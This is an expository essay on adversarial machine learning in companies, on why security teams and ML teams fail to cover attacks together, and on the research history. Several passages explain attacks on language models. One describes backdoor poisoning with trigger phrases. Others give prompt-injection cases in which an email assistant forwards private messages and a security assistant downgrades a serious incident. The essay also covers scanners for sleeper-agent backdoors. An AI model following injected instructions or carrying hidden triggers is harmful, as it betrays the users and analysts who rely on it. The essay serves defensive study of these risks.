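# Adversarial Machine Learning in Industry: The Gap Between Security Teams and Machine Learning Teams

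## The attacks and the two professions that could stop them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer, whereas a machine learning model learns its rules from examples. To build a spam filter, for instance, engineers give a training algorithm many emails marked "spam" or "not spam", and the algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Anyone who can influence the examples or choose the finished model's inputs can therefore change its outputs without changing the code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the field by this feature and covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of learned systems.

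Two groups of employees have the knowledge needed to defend a machine learning system. The machine learning team, made up of data scientists, data engineers and machine learning engineers, builds and runs the models. The security team, usually led by a chief information security officer (CISO), protects the organization's systems and includes engineers, analysts and incident responders. The two teams often work separately and have different training, tools and duties. How much this separation matters depends on what is needed to defend against each attack.

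### One model, from its data to its daily use

*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) describes machine learning engineers' work as a continual loop, based on interviews with 18 engineers who worked on chatbots, autonomous vehicles, finance and other applications. Engineers collect and label data, experiment to improve the model, evaluate it over several stages of deployment, and then monitor it for drops in performance. A company that builds its own email filter, for example, has to repeat these steps because spammers change their habits and the filter needs fresh examples.

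Poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model learns, and it happens during data collection. An attacker can poison a spam filter without breaking in, because the filter learns from the emails it receives. Vassilev and colleagues report that in about 2016 attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to skew its spam classifier so that later malicious messages would get through. In the same year Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that updated itself from conversations on Twitter, and took it down within 24 hours because users had taught it to post abusive messages. Crude poisoning like this makes a model worse overall, so a team that monitors its accuracy will usually notice.

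A backdoor, which is harder to notice, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a chosen trigger. The email filter would sort ordinary mail correctly but pass anything that contained a certain phrase. Earlier research assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make very large models impractical to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) gives evidence against that assumption. In its experiments, nearly the same number of poisoned examples worked on language models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), even though the larger models trained on 20 times more clean data.

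Many companies start with a model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it, which means they train it a little further on their own data. A malicious supplier can also plant the backdoor in the model before delivering it, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such backdoors survived the customer's fine-tuning.

The team then evaluates the filter by running it on labelled emails it has set aside and counting the errors. If none of those emails contains the trigger, a backdoored filter can score as well as a clean one, and the team ships it.

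Once the filter is in use, attackers can send it inputs of their own design. Evasion means changing an input so that a deployed model gets it wrong, and such an input is an adversarial example. The classic version is an optimization problem. Given a classifier *f* and an input *x*, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong answer *t*:

minimize ‖δ‖ subject to *f*(*x* + δ) = *t*

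For images, δ can be so small that a person sees no difference. Real attackers often skip the mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing webpage detector. Among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. The identity-checking service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks. In a later case, a man allegedly used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the service.

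Other attackers want the model itself. In model stealing, they send it many queries and reconstruct its function from the answers. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard, cites researchers who recovered a credit-risk model on the BigML platform in ten minutes with 1,150 queries. Even an inexact copy can be useful to a competitor or to attackers who want to practise on it. For example, researchers got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by training a substitute model and studying it.

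An attacker can also query a model to learn about its training data. In the mildest form, the attacker learns only whether a particular person's record was in the training set, but if the set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, the attacker learns that the person has the disease. Stronger attacks on generative models, which produce text or images, recover parts of the training data itself.

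Finally, suppose the company adds an assistant, built on a large language model, that reads and summarizes employees' email. An attacker could then use prompt injection, which means placing text in the model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker may type the text directly or leave it in an email or webpage that the model will process later. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs a user's text as a command. In their example, the assistant forwards private messages to the attacker's inbox.

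Monitoring is the last stage of the cycle, but it can give attackers another chance to tamper with training data if the model keeps learning after release. A spam filter that retrains on last month's mail, for example, collects training data while it is in use. Gmail's filter, Tay and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal all kept learning after release, and in each case the attackers counted on updates to carry their material into the model. Those who poisoned VirusTotal used near-copies of one ransomware family.

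### What a machine learning team does and measures

The machine learning team runs that whole loop, and the practices that make it successful have little to do with attackers. Shankar and colleagues found that success in production depended on velocity (trying ideas quickly), validation (catching errors early) and versioning (keeping old versions of models and data). *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production (2024)*, a later account of the same interviews, replaces validation with visibility. Some of these practices still help with defense, since a team that kept last month's filter can go back to it.

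The team's performance measures are a bigger difficulty. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers, who typically judged their models by a few standard measures. Precision is the share of flagged emails that are spam. Recall is the share of all spam that the filter flags. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the model separates two classes over all possible thresholds. Each is a kind of average over a sample of mail, but an attacker chooses which emails to send. If a filter is right on 99.9 per cent of test emails but wrong on every email that contains a certain phrase, the attacker will use that phrase every time.

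Robustness is how well a model holds up in that worst case, and improving it tends to worsen performance in the average case. One of the better defences against evasion is adversarial training, in which engineers generate adversarial examples, label them correctly and add them to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that this usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and makes training more expensive. Companies, however, reward the team for accuracy and delivery. Several of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed worked to tight deadlines, and where a model had a financial purpose, lower accuracy reduced revenue. So a machine learning engineer who hardens a model may well make the team's results look worse.

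### What a security team does

Security staff begin by thinking about attackers. They decide who may log in, read a database or change code. They collect records of events, such as the start of a new process on a computer, in a central system where analysts look for anything abnormal. They also find and repair vulnerabilities, and they run the response when an attack succeeds. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), a Microsoft paper based on interviews with 28 organizations, uses ransomware to illustrate the usual response. Responders work out which other machines had a connection to the infected one, cut them off from the network, and examine them to find the cause, after which someone installs a patch.

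Much of this depends on shared records such as Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public numbering system for software flaws. For example, an Internet Explorer flaw that let attackers run their own code remotely is listed as CVE-2020-0674, and its base severity is 7.5 out of 10 on a companion scoring system. Any company can use the number to check whether it runs the affected software and has the fix.

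The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) moves the work earlier by building security steps into each stage of making software. Microsoft developed it after the Code Red worm exploited an error in a single line of code to spread through the company's web server in July 2001. The following January, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix the known security bugs. The SDL grew from those pairings. Siva Kumar and colleagues credit it with reducing reported vulnerabilities by 45 per cent from Windows XP to Windows Vista and by 91 per cent from SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005. These are Microsoft's figures about its own products, and much else changed between the versions, but the practice spread to well over a hundred other organizations.

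Writing a threat model is an important step in securing a machine learning model. This document lists who might attack, what they can reach and what they want. For the email filter, one entry might describe a spammer who wants mail delivered and can send messages and find out whether they arrive, but cannot see inside the model. Another might describe a rival who can query the filter thousands of times and wants to copy it. These attackers call for different defences, because a limit on queries will hinder the rival but barely affect the spammer.

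A red team tests such assumptions by attacking its own organization's systems or a client's, and an AI red team does this to AI systems. Siva Kumar and colleagues would involve both professions in assessing risk, which depends on an attack's impact and likelihood. The model's developers would write the threat model, which addresses impact, and an independent security team would run the red-team exercise, which helps to assess likelihood.

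### Why neither profession is enough

Most of the security team's tools look for people doing things they have no permission to do. The 2019 catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard lists eleven deliberate attacks on machine learning and records whether each breaks a traditional technical rule on access or authorization. Seven do not, including evasion, poisoning and model stealing. A spammer, for example, can poison a filter just by sending emails. The catalogue counts backdoors as a violation, but only because it assumes a malicious supplier. A backdoor that enters through public data breaks no access rule either.

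*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes a hypothetical security operations centre that uses an AI assistant to summarize alerts and recommend a severity for each. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident, so no human analyst sees it. Because the attacker has not stolen a password or exploited a server, a conventional penetration test, in which hired attackers try to break into a system, could correctly find nothing wrong with the infrastructure. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want testers to count induced behaviour of this sort, but not ordinary model errors, as a successful penetration, provided that the testers can name a feasible attacker and an objective that failed.

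The same paper argues just as firmly that a robust model still needs conventional security. Models run on servers, behind interfaces, under accounts with passwords. Even if no wording could fool the email filter, an intruder could copy the model, replace it or switch it off if the machine it runs on were left open to the internet. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, which is sensible for a reference work, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to one kind of attack.

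Some of the difficulty may come from how the two professions see data. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) observes that security professionals think of data in terms of access, authorization and integrity, while machine learning professionals see it as a resource for analysis. In the paper's survey, concern about attacks on models was associated with a background in security but had no significant link to a background in machine learning. However, the survey had only twelve respondents, and the result for machine learning work experience fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), so this is weak evidence at most.

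The backdoor shows the practical problem best. Mink and colleagues point out that it enters during data collection and has to be stopped there or during model development, but its effect appears only in production. Suppose a backdoored email filter lets through a malicious attachment that infects a laptop. The security analyst can isolate the laptop and block the sender, but finding the poisoned examples and retraining the model requires somebody who knows the training data. That person may never hear about the infection, and the machine learning team will see no change in the filter's accuracy.

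Threat coverage is the share of relevant threats for which someone is assigned, able to see the attack and able to act. All three conditions must hold for the same threat. A company that lists ten threats to its models might have an owner for eight, a way to detect six and a way to fix seven, but meet all the conditions for only three, giving it 30 per cent coverage. Assessing coverage for an attack on a deployed model therefore requires finding out who would notice it, who could fix it and who is assigned to do so.

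## How the research field came from two communities

Two groups of researchers began studying attacks on machine learning models for different reasons. The first started in 2004 with spam filters, which already had real attackers. The second started in 2013 with image-recognition networks, to understand what such networks learn. The groups came to use much of the same mathematics, but they made different assumptions about the attacker, which affect which defences look useful to a company.

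### Spam filters

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that almost all data-mining algorithms assumed that the analyst's use of the data would not affect how it was generated. Spammers violated this assumption. Once filters had learned to recognize spam by its words, spammers broke up the telltale words with punctuation and added innocent ones to their messages.

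Dalvi and colleagues treated filtering as a game in which both sides have costs. Changing an email *x* into *x′* costs the spammer *W*(*x*, *x′*), and getting it delivered instead of blocked is worth Δ*U*. The spammer finds the cheapest change that gets the email past the filter and makes it only if

*W*(*x*, *x′*) < Δ*U*

because there is no point in disguising an advertisement until it no longer sells anything. The researchers computed this best response to a filter that adds up a score for each word, and then built a second filter that expected it. In their experiments the second filter could do far better than the standard one. Their model did assume, however, that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer knew the filter's scores.

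In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) replaced this all-knowing spammer with one who has to experiment. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and changes the first into the second a word at a time. The word that flips the filter's decision must be one that affects its score. The spammer can then search for a message that gets through and is as close as possible to the best sales pitch. Lowd and Meek proved that this is practical against a linear filter, which adds up weighted features. If the features record only whether each word is present, and all changes count equally, the spammer can find a message that changes the pitch at most twice as much as necessary. The number of test messages needed grows only polynomially with the number of features.

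The work soon extended beyond evasion. In 2006, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, classified attacks on learning systems in general and proposed defences. Huang and colleagues published a classification in 2011 that Kakkad and colleagues still use. It sorts attacks by whether the attacker can influence the training data or only the finished model's inputs, by the kind of security violation, and by how specific the target is. An integrity violation gets something harmful past the model, an availability violation causes so many errors that the system becomes useless, and a privacy violation extracts information about the model or its data.

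An attack on SpamBayes, a real spam filter, shows how the categories combine. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the filter useless with access to only 1 per cent of its training messages. They put ordinary words into spam so that the filter would learn to block legitimate mail. In Huang's terms, the attack influenced training, violated availability and had no particular target. A second version targeted specific emails and stopped victims from receiving them.

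### Image networks

Deep learning researchers found similar attacks without looking for them. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, reported that a change too small for a person to see could make a deep network mislabel an image. *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli's history of the field, explains that Szegedy's team was looking for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer, to see what the network had learned. The team expected that it would need to change the background or the object's shape. It named the altered images "adversarial examples" and found that many of them also caused errors in networks with different designs or different training data.

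The next step was a faster recipe, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy gave in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, and then moves every pixel in the harmful direction by the same small amount ε:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, and *y* is the correct label. This method made it practical to generate adversarial examples throughout training, which earlier methods had been too slow to do. The paper also noted that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness as deep networks, a weakness that spam researchers had been exploiting for a decade.

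Biggio and Roli complain about this lack of contact. They write that many papers date adversarial machine learning from 2014 and rediscover things that researchers on spam and malware already knew. In one of their examples, the designers of a detector for malicious PDF files reported in 2013 that the most aggressive attack they could think of got only 0.025 per cent of malicious files past it. They credited the detector's complex, nonlinear decision rule. Biggio's team suspected that the attack was too simple. The team used the model's gradient to choose the changes, as Szegedy's team was doing independently, and evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. Biggio's team also showed that an attacker without access to a model could practise on a substitute. Deep learning researchers later developed substitute models independently and used them to break a defence called distillation.

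Biggio and Roli are claiming priority for their own work, so their account needs some independent support. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues agree in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that research on small changes developed mostly without close connections to the earlier work, but they cite Biggio and Roli for this. The publication dates show that the spam work came first, but it is harder to establish how many deep learning researchers had read it.

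### A digit and a sales pitch

Suppose a classifier reads handwritten digits from images of 28 × 28 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Under the usual rules of the deep learning papers, the attacker receives an image *x* from the test set and may change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, say 0.3. The attacker's problem is to

maximize *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.3

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. The attacker wants an error and nothing else. The researcher reports robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly after the worst change anyone could find, and a defence succeeds if it raises that share.

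A spammer, by contrast, chooses the starting message and can rewrite all of it as long as it still sells. Suppose delivery is worth 10 to the spammer and the message scores 6 points too high to pass the filter. Misspelling some words costs 1 in lost sales and lowers the score by 3 points. Adding a paragraph of ordinary text costs 2 and lowers it by 4. Removing the product's name costs 9 and lowers it by 6. The spammer will misspell words and add the paragraph, which together cost 3 and lower the score by 7.

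If engineers then retrain the filter so that neither trick helps, the spammer can still make a profit of 1 by removing the name. Another obstacle that costs 2 to get round would end the attack by making it unprofitable, even though a message that fools the filter still exists. Robust accuracy would not measure this success.

The pixel limit also fits poorly with what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues observe that moving an image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is usually a large change by these measures. Biggio and Roli add that searching for the smallest possible change is suited to studying how sensitive a network is, but a real attacker would use all the freedom available to make the wrong answer as certain as possible.

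### Criticism from machine learning and from security

Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, worked mostly at Google Brain, so this criticism came from within deep learning research. They ranked attackers by how much freedom they have, from those who must make an undetectable change to a given input to those who can submit anything. They looked for a real product whose attacker would need the change to be undetectable, and found none. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture heavily to avoid detection, because the viewers want the stream to continue. Researchers often justified their work with the example of a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead.

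They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model gets an ordinary input wrong. Many published defences lower accuracy on ordinary inputs and so make this attack more likely to work. They then attacked the best available defence for handwritten digits, which other researchers had failed to break within the 0.3 limit, without keeping to that limit. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit readable, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, typically within six tries, and required no knowledge of the model.

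In the paper itself, Goodfellow disagreed with part of this. He argued that ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to security because much depends on whether attackers can easily find an error and repeat it. The right balance between accuracy and robustness depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a hardened model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. He also defended the study of small changes as basic research that might help security later. That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the main criticism, because Gilmer and colleagues were objecting to papers that promised security without naming an attacker.

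In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) reported on deployed Microsoft systems with millions of users, to which they had full access. Their team included both machine learning theorists and specialists in systems security. Many of the weaknesses they found lay in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. For example, if one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next had to work on data it was never meant to handle.

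The team's attacks seldom worked the first time, even though the team knew every component and every model parameter. It therefore recommended that a system stop answering anyone who sends several bad inputs in a row. This follows an old security principle called work factor, which means making an attack take more effort than it is worth. The principle is close to what Dalvi and colleagues had modelled for spam.

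Evtimov and colleagues found that security staff also had things to learn. Security engineers expect to release a fix as soon as they have one, but other software often relied on a model's outputs following a particular pattern. Engineers therefore had to keep old versions running beside new ones, and known weaknesses lasted for long periods. The team had more success when it left the model unchanged and added separate checks around it that engineers could update quickly. The team gave no counts and did not name the products, so its account is better evidence that such problems occur than of how common they are.

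### Shared venues and what remains apart

People from both fields had places to meet well before these criticisms. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) lists a 2007 workshop on adversarial environments at the leading machine learning conference NIPS, a 2010 special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, and a 2012 workshop at Dagstuhl in Germany. The longest-running is AISec, the Artificial Intelligence and Security workshop. It began in 2008 at a major computer security conference, according to *SoK* (2016), a survey of machine learning in security. In 2023 the engineering association IEEE added a full conference, SaTML, on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

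Most of these venues are older than the deep learning work. AISec held its tenth meeting in 2017, the year Biggio and Roli complained that newcomers were ignoring earlier results. A shared workshop evidently helps its attendees but may do little for a much larger group arriving from elsewhere.

Security researchers also neglected good machine learning practice. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) identified ten mistakes in how security researchers use machine learning and found them widespread. Such mistakes can make a malware or intrusion detector look better than it is.

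The older habits persist. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a small change to a natural input and credits Szegedy's team with the first observation. This definition is sensible for a mathematical study of networks, but as a description of real attacks it would leave out most spam.

The field has also divided further. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a research agenda from the think tank RAND and the AI security company Irregular, describes how "AI security" once meant mainly adversarial machine learning. It now also covers protecting model weights (a model's parameters) from theft, judging whether models help people carry out cyberattacks, and containing AI agents that might act maliciously. Some people use the term to mean protecting AI systems, while others use it to mean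 the effects of AI on national security. "Control" can refer to steering AI systems in general or to one specific set of safeguards.

Gekker and colleagues warn that without a common language, researchers, practitioners, funders and policymakers may work in isolation from one another. They propose a shared glossary and workshops for researchers in machine learning security, AI safety, alignment, trustworthy AI and AI ethics. Their proposal leaves out the security staff who protect ordinary company systems. The experts they consulted ranked a standard taxonomy ninth among priorities for cost-effectiveness and did not place it in the top ten for importance.

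The priorities reflect the opinions of a small group of experts. Fourteen people attended the workshop that scored them, and seven more judged how hard each would be to carry out. The agenda discloses that Irregular sells testing services that several of the recommendations would promote, but it does not list shared terminology among those recommendations.

### From research habits to company teams

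Research habits could plausibly affect how companies work. An engineer who learned about attacks from image research may think of them as invisible pixel changes and see no connection to a fraud detector. Robust accuracy is a property of a model, so a machine learning team can easily add it to its other measures. The cost of an attack, however, depends on accounts, query limits and what the attacker stands to gain, which other staff may control.

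However, the two research groups do not match the two professions exactly. Both Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek published at KDD, a data-mining conference, so people who built models started what later became the security side of the field. They paid attention to attackers because attackers targeted spam filters every day. The application may therefore matter more than the profession, since a machine learning team that runs a spam filter has attackers to think about and one that forecasts demand for spare parts may have none.

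The timing also makes it hard to attribute the divide within companies to the two research communities. Microsoft paired security experts with its developers in early 2002, before either body of research existed, so at least one large company already had a gap between the two groups in ordinary software. None of the research described here traces a company's team structure to academic habits. Studies that compare academic threat models with practice can show that researchers assumed the wrong attacker, but that would not explain why a company has two teams. More likely, many companies already had separate security teams, with procedures designed for ordinary software, when they began using machine learning.

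## Which software security practices had no counterpart for models

The interviews that Siva Kumar and colleagues published in 2020 show how well those procedures carried over to machine learning. At each of 28 organizations, the researchers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure. Depending on the organization's size, these roles were held by people on different teams, people on the same team, or a single person. The paper doesn't break down its results this way, so readers can't tell whether organizations with separate teams were less prepared.

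All 28 organizations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but they still focused on ordinary security. One analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main dangers and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Only 5 organizations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and 6, all large organizations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it.

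The researchers then asked each organization which of the eleven attacks in the 2019 catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning and six chose model stealing. Four chose backdoors, and another four chose model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct private training data. Three chose membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. Only two chose adversarial examples, the main subject of deep learning research on attacks, and nobody chose the physical kind, such as an altered road sign. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that none of the organizations made things like cars or drones.

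"Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives" suggests that poisoning ranked first among attacks because of Tay, Microsoft's chatbot. A medium-sized financial technology company that used models to recommend products said it worried about inappropriate recommendations "like attack on Tay". If Tay influenced the answers, the ranking may partly reflect how famous each attack was. The interviewers worked for Microsoft, which may also have brought Tay to mind.

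Many security analysts also mistakenly assumed that popular machine learning toolkits, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, were hardened against these attacks, because they expected large companies to test the libraries they release. Customers who rented models as an online service likewise expected the provider to make them robust. Sixteen of the organizations built models with toolkits and ten rented them, so all but two relied on outside software or services.

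### How far to trust the numbers

The paper's introduction says that 25 of the 28 organizations lacked the right tools to secure their models, but its results section says 22 of 25, because three government organizations did not answer the question satisfactorily. The introduction's figure may include those three, or it may be the number that answered, mistakenly given as the number that lacked tools. The safest reading is that 22 said they lacked the tools, 3 said they had them and 3 gave no usable answer.

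The paper contains other errors. The votes for the top threat add up to 29, although each of the 28 organizations had only one. The list of industries also adds up to 29, and its security-sensitive entries (cybersecurity, healthcare, government, consulting and banking) add up to 23, not the 22 given in the text. Counting one organization twice would explain these differences, but the tables of company size and development method add up to 28. The paper also quotes a large retailer, though its list of industries doesn't include retail. It says that organizations cared most about privacy breaches, but poisoning got ten votes, while the two privacy attacks, model inversion and membership inference, got seven in total. These errors don't change the general picture, but small differences in the ranking mean little.

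The sample is a bigger limitation. Eighteen of the organizations had more than 1,000 employees, most operated in the United States or Europe, and none was a startup. The researchers chose organizations with fairly mature machine learning, and most were in fields that take security seriously. Their lack of preparation is more striking because they should have been better prepared than average. The interviews also predate the widespread use of chatbots built on large language models, so they offer evidence about how the gap began but can't show how large it is today.

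### How Microsoft joined its security experts to its developers

Siva Kumar and colleagues compared machine learning with the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which all 28 organizations knew from ordinary software. After the Code Red worm, Bill Gates sent all of Microsoft a memo on trustworthy computing in January 2002. In February, according to an eWeek timeline, the company pulled more than 70 development teams off their projects for security training. Windows Central's *From a Bill Gates memo to an industry practice* describes the whole Windows division stopping work. Siva Kumar's team writes that Microsoft halted all new software development, which may be too broad. Steve Lipner, who helped create the SDL, recalls in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that senior leaders authorized it about two years after the memo. Microsoft published the SDL in 2008.

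*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes Microsoft's process for developing secure software. Microsoft already had a central security team before 2002, and kept it separate from the product teams. Under the process, each product team asked the central team for an adviser, called a "security buddy", who stayed with the project from planning to release. All engineers on products covered by the process took yearly training, because few graduates knew how to write secure software. Even those who had studied security were more likely to have learned about cryptography than about common coding errors. Before a product's release, the central team carried out a final review that the product team could not do for itself.

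The early results were encouraging. In the two years after Microsoft released a new version of the web server that Code Red had attacked, the company issued only one security bulletin for that version, but Lipner and Howard thought it was too soon to draw firm conclusions.

Microsoft's experience suggests that separate teams can work if a company gives them fixed points of contact. However, an adviser can help only if they know what to recommend. For ordinary software, the central team could show developers a coding error, explain how to avoid it and give them a tool to find similar ones. Part of what the SDL lacks for machine learning is this kind of advice.

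A gap is organizational if it would close when one person had full training in both security and machine learning and did both jobs, because the knowledge exists and the company has to bring it together. Otherwise, the gap is technical, and reorganizing the company won't close it.

### Finding weaknesses before release

Security analysts look up known attacks in ATT&CK, a public catalogue run by the non-profit MITRE. Each entry describes a technique, lists the groups that use it and gives ways to detect it. In 2020 there was no equivalent catalogue of attacks on models, although researchers had published more than 1,900 papers on them since 2014. This gap was organizational, because nothing about a learned model prevents anyone from compiling such a catalogue. MITRE and others have since done so.

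One difficulty was that many of the published attacks were not known to have been used by real attackers. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), by staff at a Carnegie Mellon centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, discusses this problem. Academic researchers write a threat model by stating what they assume an attacker can do, while security staff investigate what attackers can do in practice or have already done. "Threat model" can therefore mean either an assumption or a finding, and a catalogue needs to make clear which it contains.

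Secure coding rules prevent known mistakes. For example, programmers who use safer functions for handling text are less likely to cause a buffer overrun, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Nobody knows an equivalent rule for training a model that resists attack. Spring and colleagues compare the problem with floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle decimals, which also has known errors but can be used safely. There was no known safe way to train a model by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the model's numbers to reduce its error. Although this gap is technical, Siva Kumar and colleagues still saw a use for imperfect guidance that depends on the stakes. In ordinary software, for instance, an outdated random-number function is acceptable for numbering processes but not for protecting secrets.

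Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the database its command and the user's text separately, so that the text can't run as a command. Current language models don't enforce this separation, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's experts warn that defenders may never fully stop prompt injection and should concentrate on limiting the damage, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

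Static analysis tools read code without running it. They map the orders in which a program's statements can run and search that map for patterns that usually mean a mistake. Such a tool can find a bug in TensorFlow's own code, but a trained model is a very large set of numbers, and nobody has a list of which patterns in them are mistakes. This gap is also technical, but it has narrowed. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for language models whose parameters anyone can download. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* notes that the scanner needs those parameters, so customers can't use it on a model they only rent.

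Dynamic analysis, which looks for flaws by running the program, transfers better. One form, fuzzing, feeds a program malformed inputs to provoke errors. By 2020 engineers could test models in a similar way with free toolkits that generated adversarial examples, but extending these to model stealing and privacy attacks still required technical work. Siva Kumar and colleagues also wanted companies to make an organizational change by running the tests automatically whenever engineers modified a system, as they do with ordinary security tests.

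Red teaming was standard for critical software, but in 2020 the researchers knew of only one AI red team in industry, at Facebook. The gap was organizational, since testers can send inputs to a model just as attackers do, and many companies have since set up such teams. Acting on the results is harder. Lipner and Howard treat an attack by testers as a final check. If it finds many flaws, they say, developers should return to earlier steps, such as code review and automated scanning, because those must have failed. For a model, those earlier steps are missing or incomplete, so testers may find a weakness that the developers don't know how to remove.

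### Noticing an attack and scoring the weakness

Security teams collect records from computers, but before they can do the same with a model, someone has to decide which events matter. Siva Kumar and colleagues recommend that developers run the attacks they most fear against their own system, check that the attacks leave traces in the records, and send those records to the security team. Without them, analysts cannot see what is happening to the model. For an email filter, the records might include each message's sender, text and spam score. The machine learning team could already store all this, so the gap is organizational.

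Analysts also need rules for spotting an attack. For ordinary software, they write these in a common format called Sigma so that other companies can use what one analyst discovers. Evasion is hard to describe in such a rule because the attacker sends a permitted input to a model that is running normally. The obstacle is technical, and Siva Kumar's team cites research by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. Model stealing, however, can require thousands of queries, and analysts know how to look for unusual volumes of traffic. The obstacle to writing rules for it is mainly organizational, though a patient attacker could spread the queries over many accounts.

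A scanner can match the installed version of an ordinary program to its CVE numbers. Spring and colleagues examined what would happen if weaknesses in machine learning also got CVE numbers. Their example was a notice published by their own centre, warning that attackers can cause errors in any classifier trained by gradient descent.

The severity score for software vulnerabilities assumes a reasonable worst case. An attacker might reach the classifier over a network, without a password or help from a user, and could automate the attack. If the classifier steered a car, an error might cause a crash. Together, these conditions produce the maximum score of 10.0. The same weakness in an app that sorts holiday photos would get the same identifying number and score, because both models came from the same training method. The score is of little use for setting priorities if it depends on the most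 dangerous possible product.

Nobody owns gradient descent, so no supplier is responsible for fixing the flaw, and products rarely disclose how their models were trained. Giving each model its own CVE number would be more precise, but every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every release would have an unfixed flaw. Many organizations require staff to fix numbered flaws promptly, and these could not be fixed. The centre's analysts disagreed about how to classify the notice. It seemed to qualify for a CVE number under the rules, but several of them preferred to list it as a general category of weakness.

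One case that did fit the system was CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID that the company fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Face ID has a single owner and a clear security purpose, so there was someone to receive the report and a rule that the flaw had broken.

The gap in scoring is therefore technical, but the gap in reporting is largely organizational. Security researchers usually warn a supplier before they publish a flaw, whereas machine learning researchers usually publish without warning. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) noted that suppliers still differed significantly in whether and how they acknowledged flaws specific to AI.

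### Containing and investigating an attack

A model's connections are harder to trace than those of a computer infected with ransomware, because other systems act on the model's outputs. If a company switches off its email filter, unfiltered mail may flood in, and any system trained on the filter's past decisions may already have learned its errors. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest research into isolating models in separate containers, much as antivirus software quarantines a file. Part of the gap is technical, but a company could close much of it by recording which systems use each model and planning how to run without it. The machine learning team would have to supply most of that record before an attack.

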